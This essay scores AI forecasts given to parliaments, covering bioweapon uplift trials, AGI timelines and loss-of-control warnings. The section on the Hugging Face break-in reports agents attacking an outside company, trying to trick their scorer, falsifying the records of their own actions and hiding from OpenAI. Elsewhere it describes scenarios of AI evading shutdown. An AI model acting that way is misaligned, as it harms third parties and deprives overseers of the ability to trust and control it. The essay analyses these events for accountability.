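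Citron had the advantage of describing something that was already common, and she gave no numbers. Her warning was still the most useful of the hearing, though members spent most of their time on politicians. A candidate shown in a fake can call a press conference, and reporters will check the story, but a schoolgirl has no such help, and the image humiliates her even if everyone knows it is fake. Westling's comparison with Photoshop fails here because that harm remains even after people learn to doubt what they see.

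Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, making it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. The act gave websites until May 2026 to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a complaint. Westling's expectation that society would adapt without broad legislation therefore proved wrong for this kind of fake.

The largest known episode came before that deadline. Around New Year 2026, users of X found that Grok would undress people in photographs on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that it had produced about three million sexualised pictures in 11 days, some 23,000 of them apparently of children. The group's definition of sexualised included adults in underwear or swimwear, and it did not establish how many pictures showed real people.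 Even if only one in a hundred did, that would be twice the total number of deepfake videos Deeptrace found in 2019.

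## July to November 2023: biological weapons and loss of control

On July 25, 2023, ten weeks after Sam Altman's appearance, the same Senate Judiciary subcommittee held another hearing on AI. Its three witnesses were worried about more serious dangers than fake videos. Dario Amodei ran Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he counts as both a company witness and a lab leader. The other two were academic witnesses. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on deep learning. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, had co-written the textbook that correctly dated the computer's victory at chess.

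Amodei named a particular danger, biological weapons, and expected it within two to three years. That period is now over.

### A forecast in three versions

Amodei's forecast was based on a six-month study that Anthropic ran with biosecurity experts. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, described the results only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing. He said some steps in using biology to cause harm need specialist knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. The AI systems of 2023 could fill in some of those steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating to the systems expected in two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that AI would be able to fill in all of them, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

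He dropped that condition when he spoke, telling members that there was a substantial risk of AI filling in every missing piece, "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. Asked about countermeasures, he mentioned biological risks that were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". Near the end he advised senators to "really target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024".

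So a senator might have taken a figure of 20% from Amodei's written statement, but well over 50% from his spoken answers. Tim Persons and Greg Brockman had also been firmer aloud than on paper in 2018. Most of the room heard the spoken version, but the written one deserves more weight because Amodei had time to choose the words.

The forecast has five parts, and they need different evidence.

| Part | Amodei's wording | What would settle it |
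|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI able to "fill in all the missing pieces" | Tests of whether AI supplies the specialist knowledge the work requires |
| People enabled | "many more actors" | Trials that compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet |
| Probability | "substantial risk", later "likely" | Nothing, for a single forecast without a number |
| Window | "2-3 years" | Models available between July 2025 and July 2026 |
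| Condition | No "appropriate guardrails and mitigations" | Whether the models people could use had effective safeguards |

He did not forecast that anyone would carry out an attack.

Amodei called his reasoning a "straightforward extrapolation" and listed its ingredients. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, the speed of chips was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these give

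$$2 \times 1.4 \times 2 \approx 5.7 \quad\text{to}\quad 5 \times 2 \times 2 = 20$$

times as much effective power a year. Over two years at the slow rate that is a 32-fold increase, and over three years at the fast rate it is 8,000-fold.

The hardware part of Amodei's prediction has held up. It implied that training compute would grow by a factor of 2.8 to 10 each year, and Epoch AI estimates that it grew a little under fourfold a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 4 in July 2025. Amodei's range was much more accurate than Brockman's figure of a doubling every three and a half months, perhaps because it was wide and described a slower trend.

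But the extrapolation was less straightforward than he made it sound. The formula doesn't show how much power a model needs before it can supply the missing steps, so he relied on the judgement of Anthropic's experts, who had seen results that the public had not.

### Trials of uplift

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the extra ability a person gains from AI over other available tools. Two studies published in January 2024 found little of it. In one, the RAND Corporation had small teams play attackers planning a biological attack, some with a chatbot and the internet and some with the internet alone. The chatbot made no statistically significant difference to how workable the plans were. In the other, OpenAI gave research questions to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither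 gain was statistically significant. These results fit Amodei's account of the systems of 2023.

The systems improved quickly at answering questions. *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by a researcher at the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was still unclear whether a beginner with such a model could do the physical work.

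The nonprofit Active Site tested this in the summer of 2025, at the start of Amodei's window. It recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt molecular biology tasks. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the researchers randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to use both the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They had the models' safety filters turned off, so refusals did not hold people back.

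*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts what the trial would find, before its results came out. The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group, so Amodei was one of many who expected AI to make a large difference.

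So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a moderate effect. A rough 95% range for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. That excludes the 15-point gain the forecasters expected, but AI could still have nearly doubled the success rate. The AI group also did better on 16 of 17 smaller steps, which suggests that the models helped somewhat. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same people attempted all the steps, and a few able people in one group could raise most of its scores.

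*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different result for tasks done on a computer. Beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, and beat experts on some tests, despite the models' safeguards.

The two findings are compatible. Someone who gets good answers from a model may still handle equipment clumsily, contaminate a sample or fail to notice that something has gone wrong. Laboratory skill comes partly from practice, and a chatbot can't fully replace a supervisor because it has only what the beginner thinks to describe. Beginners may also get less help from a model than it could give, because they don't know what to ask.

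All this evidence concerns beginners. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that beginners are the wrong people to study, because help for experts matters more and will come first. This is a good point about the danger, since a trained biologist already has the laboratory skills and may lack only some specialised knowledge. It is a weaker objection to using the trial to score Amodei, because he warned about many more people gaining the ability.

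### What the laboratories decided

Anthropic and OpenAI both changed how they classified their models at about the time Amodei had named. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter protections its policy requires for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model had reached that level, though it had not established that it had. In the company's own small trial, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon averaged 63% with the model and 25% without it.

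OpenAI took a similar step on July 17, 2025, eight days before Amodei's window opened. It treated its new ChatGPT agent as having "high" capability in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe harm. It did the same for GPT-5 that August. Both companies added filters to block answers to dangerous requests.

The companies deliberately chose a low standard, "We can't rule it out," so that they could act before they were sure. Their decisions show that well-informed people took the risk seriously in 2025, but not that the models had filled in all the missing pieces.

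Citing Anthropic's decision as evidence for its chief executive's forecast also raises a conflict of interest. The company wrote the threshold, ran the tests and announced the result, after warning the Senate that something of the kind was coming. Anthropic markets itself as careful, so it benefits when care looks necessary, and rules about testing might burden smaller competitors more. But the filters cost money and annoy legitimate biologists, and few companies want to announce that their product might help a terrorist. OpenAI's similar decision is some reassurance, though OpenAI also has a stake in the question.

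Excluding all evidence from the two companies to address the objection still leaves the virology test, the laboratory trial and the study by Zhang and colleagues. (The last came from Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers.) The conclusion barely changes. AI had become very good at supplying expert knowledge, but beginners with AI had not become measurably better at finishing the laboratory work.

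### The verdict on the biological forecast

No large-scale biological attack with AI's help is known to have happened, during the window or since. This is very weak evidence either way, because such attacks were extremely rare before AI. If somebody made a serious attempt once every 20 years on average, the chance of a year without one would be about 95%. If AI tripled that rate, the chance would still be about 86%.

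A defender of the forecast could say that Amodei claimed only a substantial risk, and that by July 2025 the two best-known laboratories had concluded they couldn't rule the danger out. The models also kept improving for a year after the trial, and the forecast covers all models released up to July 2026. The Remote Labor Index has nothing to do with biology, but the steep rise in its scores after October 2025 suggests that a finding about mid-2025 models may be weak evidence about those of a year later.

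A critic would answer that "all the missing pieces" must include the hands-on ones, which the models of 2025 did not supply in the best direct test, even with the filters off. And if a forecaster can point to later, untested models, the forecast can never be proved wrong.

Researchers can check whether a model has a dangerous ability, despite the safeguards companies added, by testing it with the filters off, as Active Site did. One could still decline to score the predicted probability and consequences, because "substantial risk" has no number, the written version applies only without "appropriate" guardrails, and the safeguards could have prevented attacks.

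The capability prediction seems best scored as "partly borne out". AI came to supply much of the scarce expertise within the predicted time, but nobody has shown that it supplied all of it or that many more people could therefore do the work. Repeating the laboratory trial with the models of July 2026 could change the verdict in either direction. There is no way to check whether "substantial risk" was the right description in 2023.

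The condition about guardrails was only partly met. The leading companies protected their own models, but Zhang and colleagues' participants got useful answers despite such protections. Amodei had also warned senators about powerful models that anyone can download and alter. Once a developer releases such a model, he said, it can no longer monitor how people use it or withdraw their access. Developers released many such models over the next three years, and users can remove their safeguards fairly easily.

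### Other witnesses on biology

Amodei noted in his statement that Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had already raised similar concerns with senators in testimony on March 8. Matheny counts as an advocate under the sorting rule because RAND is a policy nonprofit, although he was not campaigning for anything in particular. His case is unusual because RAND later tested the concern, in the study with teams of pretend attackers, and published a result that made it look less pressing.

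On November 8, Tom Inglesby, an academic witness who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told a Senate health subcommittee that AI could make it easier to create dangerous pathogens. This warning can't be scored because it describes only a possibility. He wanted the government to assess models for this risk, and he wanted companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

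That doesn't make Inglesby a less useful witness than Amodei. Screening DNA orders is worthwhile whether AI helps would-be attackers a lot, a little or not at all, so a legislator could act on Inglesby's advice without deciding which forecast was right. Amodei's date added urgency and gave Congress a deadline, so it could tell when it was late.

### Bengio and Russell on human-level AI

Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, defined human-level AI as systems "comparable to or stronger than humans on most cognitive tasks". He had once thought it was a few decades to a century away, but now thought it could plausibly arrive "within a few years to a couple of decades". He was particularly worried that it might arrive soon, "say within 5 years", because governments would need longer than that to prepare.

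If "a few years" means three, the range runs from 2026 to 2043. It is about a fifth as wide as Brockman's 2016 range of "ten to a hundred years", which makes it more useful, but it is not yet due. Some people may think the best systems of December 2026 already meet his definition, though their many failures on freelance projects count against that. In spoken testimony he gave the range as "within a few years or decades", which has no clear upper end.

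Busy listeners seem to remember whichever end of a wide range is more striking. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, focused mostly on the short end, saying he thought all three witnesses agreed that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Bengio corrected him, saying it could take a few years or a couple of decades, because research is impossible to predict. The other two witnesses did not dispute Blumenthal's estimate, though Amodei said that truly autonomous systems would probably take longer to arrive than the biological risks.

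In a narrower remark, Bengio said that AI still lacked something related to reasoning, and that researchers "could be close to a breakthrough" on it. Fourteen months later OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Because Bengio said only that a breakthrough "could" be close, his remark can't be scored as right or wrong, but reasoning was a very good area for senators to watch.

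He also estimated that the right regulation could reduce the probability of a "rogue AI" by "maybe a factor of 100". He didn't give the starting probability, so senators could learn very little from the estimate. A fall from 10% to 0.1% would justify far more expense than a fall from one in a million to one in a hundred million.

*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* relays other people's estimates of when AGI would arrive. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, estimated 5 to 20 years, and a researcher Russell didn't name thought it was "possible from now onwards". Russell gave no estimate of his own. He defined AGI strictly, as machines that match or exceed people "in every relevant dimension". He thought adding more data and computing power was "unlikely by itself to lead to AGI" and that several conceptual breakthroughs were still needed, including a consistent internal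 model of the world and a way to plan over long periods. He thought it was very difficult to predict when researchers would find them.

This can't be checked either, because people will disagree about what counts as a conceptual breakthrough. The method behind o1 was new in some respects, but it also used much more computing power. Among the limits Russell listed were that language models could not deliberate for long before answering and still got long sums wrong. Neither was true of the best systems two years later. He had told senators not to be complacent about such limits, because many groups were working to overcome them.

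Russell supported his case for acting anyway with a story from 1933. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, gave a speech dismissing the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a selective example, because many experts have correctly said that something was decades away, and those cases are seldom retold. Russell's more general argument, that it is far better to prepare and have time to spare than to prepare too late, doesn't depend on the story.

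### Warnings about control

All three witnesses thought people might lose control of AI systems. Bengio wrote that loss of control "could emerge in as little as a few years". He thought this could happen if someone gave an AI a goal that included or implied keeping itself running, and the AI then resisted when a person tried to turn it off. Amodei expected truly autonomous systems some time after the biological risks, but perhaps not "a whole lot more" than two to three years away.

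Russell wrote that more intelligent systems given a badly specified goal could pursue it by taking steps to stop people from interfering, acquiring extra resources and deceiving people about their intentions. He wanted a compulsory kill switch for systems that "break into other computers or replicate themselves".

None of these statements is a precise forecast, because Bengio and Russell wrote about what could happen and Amodei gave only a rough timeframe. But in July 2026, two weeks short of three years after the hearing, AI systems broke into another company's computers without permission.

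### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI tested how well its agents could hack by launching tens of thousands of them, each with a piece of software to break into and each supposedly cut off from the others. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what followed. Two of the three investigators worked for METR and one for Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

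About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and set up an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them. One agent gave the others hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that the group could learn from. By July 11, roughly 700 agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

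*After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, an early report in The Decoder, relayed OpenAI's account that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. They were wrong, and as far as the investigators know, submitting the answers would have worked.

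The agents went ahead with the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. They also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained some successful falsification, all of it small-scale.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know the attack was happening. The attack faded on July 12, when many of the agents' runs ended.

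### How far the incident confirms the warnings

The incident closely matches Russell's description. The agents' objective, to pass the test, was not harmful in itself, but in pursuing it they gathered resources, attacked an outsider and worked on deceiving the people they expected to check on them. Russell's general account of how systems with badly specified objectives behave was right, but he gave no deadline, so he gets no credit for the timing.

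It fits Bengio's scenario less well. He described a system that tries to keep running and resists being turned off, whereas these agents were trying to get a passing score. OpenAI could have stopped them at any time had it known what they were doing. Loss of control had happened within three years if the term means that a developer's systems do serious unauthorised things without its knowledge, but not if it means that people can no longer stop them. Bengio's sentence can't be checked because it says only what "could" happen, and anyone who calls it prophetic should first say which meaning they intend.

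Amodei had expected biological dangers to come before dangers from autonomous systems, but the public evidence points to the reverse order. By the end of July 2026, there had been a well-documented case of agents attacking a company on their own and no known biological attack. The comparison is a little unfair, because a few hundred agents can misbehave in an afternoon at no risk to themselves, while an attack with a pathogen needs a person willing to carry it out.

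There are two reasons not to read too much into this one event. OpenAI had told the agents to break into systems as part of a hacking test, though not into this one. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. But METR had already documented dozens of smaller incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, so the behaviour was not limited to one model. The incident also surprised specialists. One of the investigators calls it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

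The evidence is better than for most forecasts about AI, but OpenAI controlled much of it. The company invited the investigators, set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They say the report notes anything important that OpenAI removed. They also admit that they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. None of this casts much doubt on the main facts, which are unflattering to OpenAI. But the full story could still be worse, particularly because the investigation did not cover a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

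Russell's remedies would have helped less than his diagnosis. He wanted companies to recall from the market any system that broke into other computers, and expected the threat of going out of business to make developers more careful. The main model responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never on the market, so there was nothing to recall. His kill switch would have applied, but it required developers to shut down a system when they detected such behaviour, and OpenAI had not detected it. A law written to his specification in 2023 could have stopped the attack only if it had also covered models that a company uses only internally and required the company to monitor what they do.

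## 2017 to 2025: forecasts given to parliaments outside the United States

In July 2023, Stuart Russell told US senators when other people expected AGI, but gave no estimate of his own. In September he told a committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of the British Parliament, that some colleagues thought there might be as little as five years to work out what to do. He was "a little more conservative", but couldn't say "with any certainty that it will take more than 20 years" (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Large language models*, transcript, 2023). His answer can't be checked, because it fits any arrival date for AGI.

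Other witnesses were more definite because the committee asked about the next three years. Its February 2024 report set out what the members themselves expected over that period, which ends in two months. A committee's conclusions are not testimony, so they should be scored separately from its witnesses' forecasts.

### The Lords in 2018

An earlier Lords committee asked in its 2017 call for evidence how AI would develop over the next 5, 10 and 20 years. Its chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, told the House of Lords (2018) that the committee had spent nine months on AI and had held workshops and made visits as well as holding formal sessions.

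The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018) reported that members had discussed a world without work and machines far cleverer than people, but believed that AI's real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". This was the report's main conclusion, but it had no date and can't be checked. It was a good guide for about five years, when the worst known harms were things like fraud and sexual imagery, but would have been a poor guide to July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

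### Two Oxford researchers, January 2023

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into governing AI on January 25, 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT appeared. The first witnesses were Maike Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning who co-wrote the 2013 estimate that 47% of US jobs were at risk, and Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford. The transcript gives Osborne's first name as Michael. Both count as academic witnesses. Osborne had also co-founded an AI company, but is classified as an academic because the witness list puts the university first.

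Osborne called prediction "a mug's game", according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). The MP Aaron Bell still asked him for some wild guesses about the next 5, 10 and 20 years. Osborne replied that AI was unlikely to compete with people at tasks that need a deep understanding of human beings, such as "leadership, mentoring, negotiation or persuasion". He was confident this would hold for at least five years.

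Those five years end in January 2028, but a forecast that something won't happen can fail early, and this one already has for persuasion. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported an experiment in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal facts about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates that had a winner. The forecast is not yet due for the other three skills.

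Cohen defined superhuman AI as AI that could do almost any task better than people. He thought it was "several years at least" away. If "several" means three, that forecast proved correct in January 2026. He also saw a small chance that it would arrive within five years and some chance that it would take another 60. This range is nearly as wide as Greg Brockman's "ten to a hundred years", but Cohen said the early end was unlikely.

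Cohen was less successful at getting MPs to take his warning seriously. When Stephen Metcalfe suggested that people could pull the plug, Cohen answered that a much smarter system would avoid raising any alarm while people could still shut it down. Metcalfe called the scenario unrealistic and asked to move on. Cohen was describing something far more capable than the agents of July 2026, but nobody shut those down either, because OpenAI didn't know about the attack.

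The second panel came from industry. Katherine Holden of techUK, a trade association, said AI could deliver a 10% increase in British GDP by the end of 2030. She appears to have taken the figure from a 2017 report by the accounting firm PwC. The forecast is not yet due, but it looks very unlikely to come true. To meet it, AI alone would have had to add about 1.2% a year to GDP from the date of the hearing, but the whole economy grew by only about 3% in the three years to 2025.

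Manish Patel, chief executive of the healthcare AI firm Jiva.ai, was more modest. Asked about the next ten years, he said AI would help doctors and radiologists but not replace them. That forecast runs to 2033, and so far nothing contradicts it, as Britain still has too few radiologists. Company witnesses rarely tell legislators how little products like their own will change. Osborne had just reminded the committee that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and that hospitals should stop training them.

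### Witnesses on the next three years

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee began taking evidence on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, in September 2023. Its call for evidence first asked how the models would develop over the next three years. It then asked what could improve confidence in such forecasts, as shown in *Capabilities and Trends of Large Language Models* (Nyamande, 2023), the reply from BCS, the British professional body for computing. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS Evidence for Communications and Digital Lords Select Committee Inquiry* (2023) gave a sensible answer to the second question. It proposed a national centre for evaluating AI, arguing that better measurement of existing models would give a better idea of how they would develop.

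Ian Hogarth made the most specific forecasts at the first hearing. He chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, so he belongs to none of the three witness groups. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that there had been one model on the scale of GPT-4 when OpenAI trained it, and that there would "probably be 10 by the middle of next year".

By the end of June 2024, the number of such models had barely reached ten. OpenAI had three (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o), Google had two (Gemini Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro), Anthropic had two (Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and Inflection, Mistral and Nvidia had one each. The forecast was narrowly correct, since the count includes OpenAI's own updates and a few models that probably used somewhat less computing power than GPT-4.

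Hogarth also said that the computing power used to train a model might grow by as much as six orders of magnitude, or a millionfold, within a decade. That implies yearly growth of

$$\left(10^{6}\right)^{1/10} = 10^{0.6} \approx 4.0$$

He expected growth to be slower than in the previous decade, when by his figures it had been a little over sixfold a year. The forecast isn't due until 2033, but it is on course, as Epoch AI's estimates imply growth of just under fourfold a year after GPT-4. In 2018, Brockman had not allowed for a slowdown.

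Witnesses asked about the next three years did not always give a forecast for that period. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor, answered the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee with a history of writing and showed it a 3D print of a clay tablet that recorded corn yields. He discussed who would control the technology but gave no forecast for the period. A week later, Peter Waggett of IBM told the committee that using AI to speed up scientific discovery would be "very big in the next few years". This forecast has a rough date, but it can't be checked because it doesn't define "very big".

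Lyric Jain gave a forecast that is much easier to score. His company, Logically, used AI to detect disinformation, so he was a company witness with an interest in the threat. He described an "influence GPT", a system that could design and run a whole propaganda campaign from a simple command. He said that none existed but that the industry expected something like it in 12 to 18 months, which meant by March 2025.

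In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had been using its Claude model to run more than 100 fake social media accounts. Claude wrote material for them and decided when each should comment, like or share. People still chose the clients and the politics, so Jain's forecast was only partly borne out. It was also less daring than it sounded, because a few weeks before the hearing an anonymous developer had demonstrated a system that wrote disinformation automatically.

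On November 21, 2023, representatives of two AI laboratories told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee how they expected models to develop over the next three years. Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind expected models that handled text, audio, images, video and software, in sizes from ones that fit on a phone to ones that need large servers. Jonas Andrulis, who ran the German company Aleph Alpha, added that models would learn to use other software and that "agents" built around them would greatly increase what they could do. OpenAI was also due to appear, but its board had dismissed Sam Altman four days earlier and nobody was available.

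Both men were right. Ghahramani's forecast was very safe, because Google announced Gemini 15 days later. Gemini handled all of those kinds of material and came in three sizes, the smallest running on a phone. Andrulis deserves more credit, because agents were still unreliable in 2023 and became central to the industry within two years.

### What the committee made of the evidence

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard 41 expert witnesses and reviewed over 900 pages of written evidence for *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). The report names the witnesses behind most of its conclusions, so readers can see whom the members believed. The table covers expectations for roughly the three years to February 2027.

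| What the committee expected | Whose evidence it used | What had happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best models cost $600 million to $3 billion to develop | Epoch AI | Some training runs probably passed $600 million | Borne out |
| Developers use up high-quality public text and turn to other methods | Epoch AI | They turned to other methods, but nobody outside can confirm that the text ran out | Partly borne out |
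| Models connect to the web, email and other software | Andrulis and Google, among others | This is routine | Borne out |
| Open models don't outclass the best closed ones | Royal Academy of Engineering, Stability AI | The best open models are some months behind | Not yet due |
| The most immediate security risks are existing crimes made easier, not new kinds of risk | Jain, Phil Blunsom of Cohere and Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group, among others | Fraud and fake sexual images spread, but AI agents also carried out attacks themselves | Partly borne out |
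| No catastrophe caused by these models | Most of its witnesses | None known | Not yet due |

The verdict on cost is partly inferred, because developers rarely publish what they spend. Epoch later estimated that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost about $490 million. It has also estimated that the cost of the largest runs grows about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would cost nearly $1.2 billion by mid-2026. Dario Amodei said in 2024 that some models then in training cost closer to $1 billion.

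Ghahramani had told the committee that Google was not short of data and that quality mattered more than quantity. The committee reported his comments on synthetic training data but took its forecast from Epoch. A few months later, Epoch revised that forecast to a later date, saying public text would likely run out between 2026 and 2032.

The committee's forecasts about work held up very well. It correctly found no plausible evidence of imminent mass unemployment. It also warned that automating the tasks in some roles could make it harder for people "to get a foot on the employment ladder". The committee gave no date or probability, so this warning can't be scored, but it fits the later payroll data on young American workers better than anything the US witnesses told Congress in 2016.

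The committee did less well on hacking. Anley had said that attackers were getting small gains in efficiency and capability from AI, which was a fair description of 2023. The committee acknowledged that later models might change this, but it left autonomous attacks out of its list of the most likely risks for the next three years. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used Claude to do most of the work in an attempt to break into about 30 organisations. The attack by OpenAI's agents came eight months later.

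### How sure was the committee?

The report defined a catastrophe well, using the threshold in the government's National Risk Register of more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 injuries or tens of billions of pounds in costs. Many American witnesses never said how bad a "catastrophic" outcome would have to be. But the report worded its definition inconsistently. The chapter on risk has "and/or" before financial damage of more than £10 billion, while the conclusion describes thousands of deaths *and* tens of billions in damage. A cyberattack that cost £20 billion and killed nobody would count only under the first wording.

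The committee also used phrases to which British intelligence analysts assign probabilities. On their official scale, "almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" means 80 to 90%, a "realistic possibility" means 40 to 50%, and a "remote chance" means no more than about 5%. These probabilities could be used to calculate Brier scores, a measure of forecast accuracy in which lower is better.

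The committee thought it "highly likely" that areas such as models' memory and their ability to complete complex tasks would improve somewhat within three years. They did, so that forecast scores between 0.01 and 0.04, but almost nobody doubted that they would. The committee saw only a "realistic possibility" of unexpected, game-changing leaps in solving real-world problems. The steep rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index surely qualifies as such a leap, so this forecast scores between 0.25 and 0.36, no better than a coin toss.

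The committee members may not have meant their words to carry the numbers on the official scale. They called it "highly likely" that AI would not threaten humanity's existence within ten years. On that scale, this leaves a 10 to 20% chance that it would, an enormous risk that is hard to reconcile with their statement that such concerns were "exaggerated". They also called the overall chance "remote", which means at most 5% and so contradicts the 10% minimum implied by "highly likely". The scores above assume that the committee was using the official scale, which is a guess.

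On existential risk, the committee sided with Blunsom, a company witness who saw no strong existential risk from language models, and with researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute. It quoted Russell's doubts but gave them little weight. The forecast that humanity would survive three years can only be scored as correct, because no one would be alive to score it if it were wrong.

The reasoning behind the ten-year forecast has held up less well than the forecast itself. Russell had said that AI could not yet make and carry out long plans in the real world, and that this was probably the biggest missing piece, but that many groups were making rapid progress on it. The committee treated this limitation as a reason for reassurance. By late 2026, AI agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so this reason had become much weaker with seven years of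 the forecast period left.

### Canada and Australia

Yoshua Bengio spoke to the Canadian House of Commons industry committee in February 2024, when it was studying Bill C-27, which included rules for high-impact AI systems. He said human-level AI could be anywhere from a few years to a couple of decades away. He had told US senators much the same seven months earlier, and neither forecast is due yet. He wanted the bill passed quickly, but it died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

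In 2024, an Australian Senate inquiry into adopting AI received an industry estimate from the Tech Council of Australia that generative AI could add between A$45 billion and A$115 billion a year to the economy by 2030. The estimate can't be scored until 2030, and it will be hard to score then because the top of the range is more than twice the bottom and national accounts don't record how much of a country's output is due to AI.

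### Long inquiries and five-minute statements

Long inquiries may get more precise forecasts, because witnesses have time to explain themselves and can submit as much as they like in writing. Epoch's evidence supports this. It gave a range in dollars and a three-year deadline, based on estimates that would have been hard to explain in a five-minute statement.

But the American hearings produced forecasts just as precise. Mitch Bainwol said which level of self-driving car would arrive and when, and Brockman gave a rate and a deadline for computing power. Hogarth and Jain gave their exact forecasts aloud in answer to questions, without needing a long inquiry. Lawrence had plenty of time but discussed clay tablets rather than giving a precise forecast. Russell and Bengio said nearly the same thing in every format. In this small sample, precision seems to have depended mostly on whether the witness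 had already worked out a number or a date.

Follow-up questions also helped. Osborne would probably not have mentioned five years if Bell had accepted that prediction was a mug's game. American members can also press witnesses, but each member has only five minutes, often to question several witnesses.

The Lords inquiry is easier to score than the American hearings because it put the same question to everyone and then gave its own answers. Each American hearing left a transcript in which witnesses disagreed, with no joint view to score. A member of the Lords who wants to know whether the committee was right about open models can look up what it expected and whose evidence it used.

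The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's report left out the two forecasts that members could have checked soonest to see how far they should trust the witnesses on longer-term questions. Its chapter on trends repeated Hogarth's forecast for the next decade but omitted his forecast of the number of GPT-4-scale models, and its pages on disinformation omitted Jain's 18-month forecast. The committee did not formally close the inquiry until November 21, 2024, nearly five months after Hogarth's forecast of the number of models came due.

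## September 2024 to June 2025: forecasts of transformative AI within a few years

When the House of Lords asked witnesses about the next three years, they mostly discussed costs, agents and disinformation. From September 2024, witnesses told Congress that AI as capable as people might be only about three years away. Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, gave the shortest forecast. On June 25, 2025, he told a US House committee that it was about 18 months away, which would be December 25, 2026.

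These witnesses were all forecasting the same technology, so it makes sense to begin with what it could do by early December 2026.

### What AI can do in December 2026

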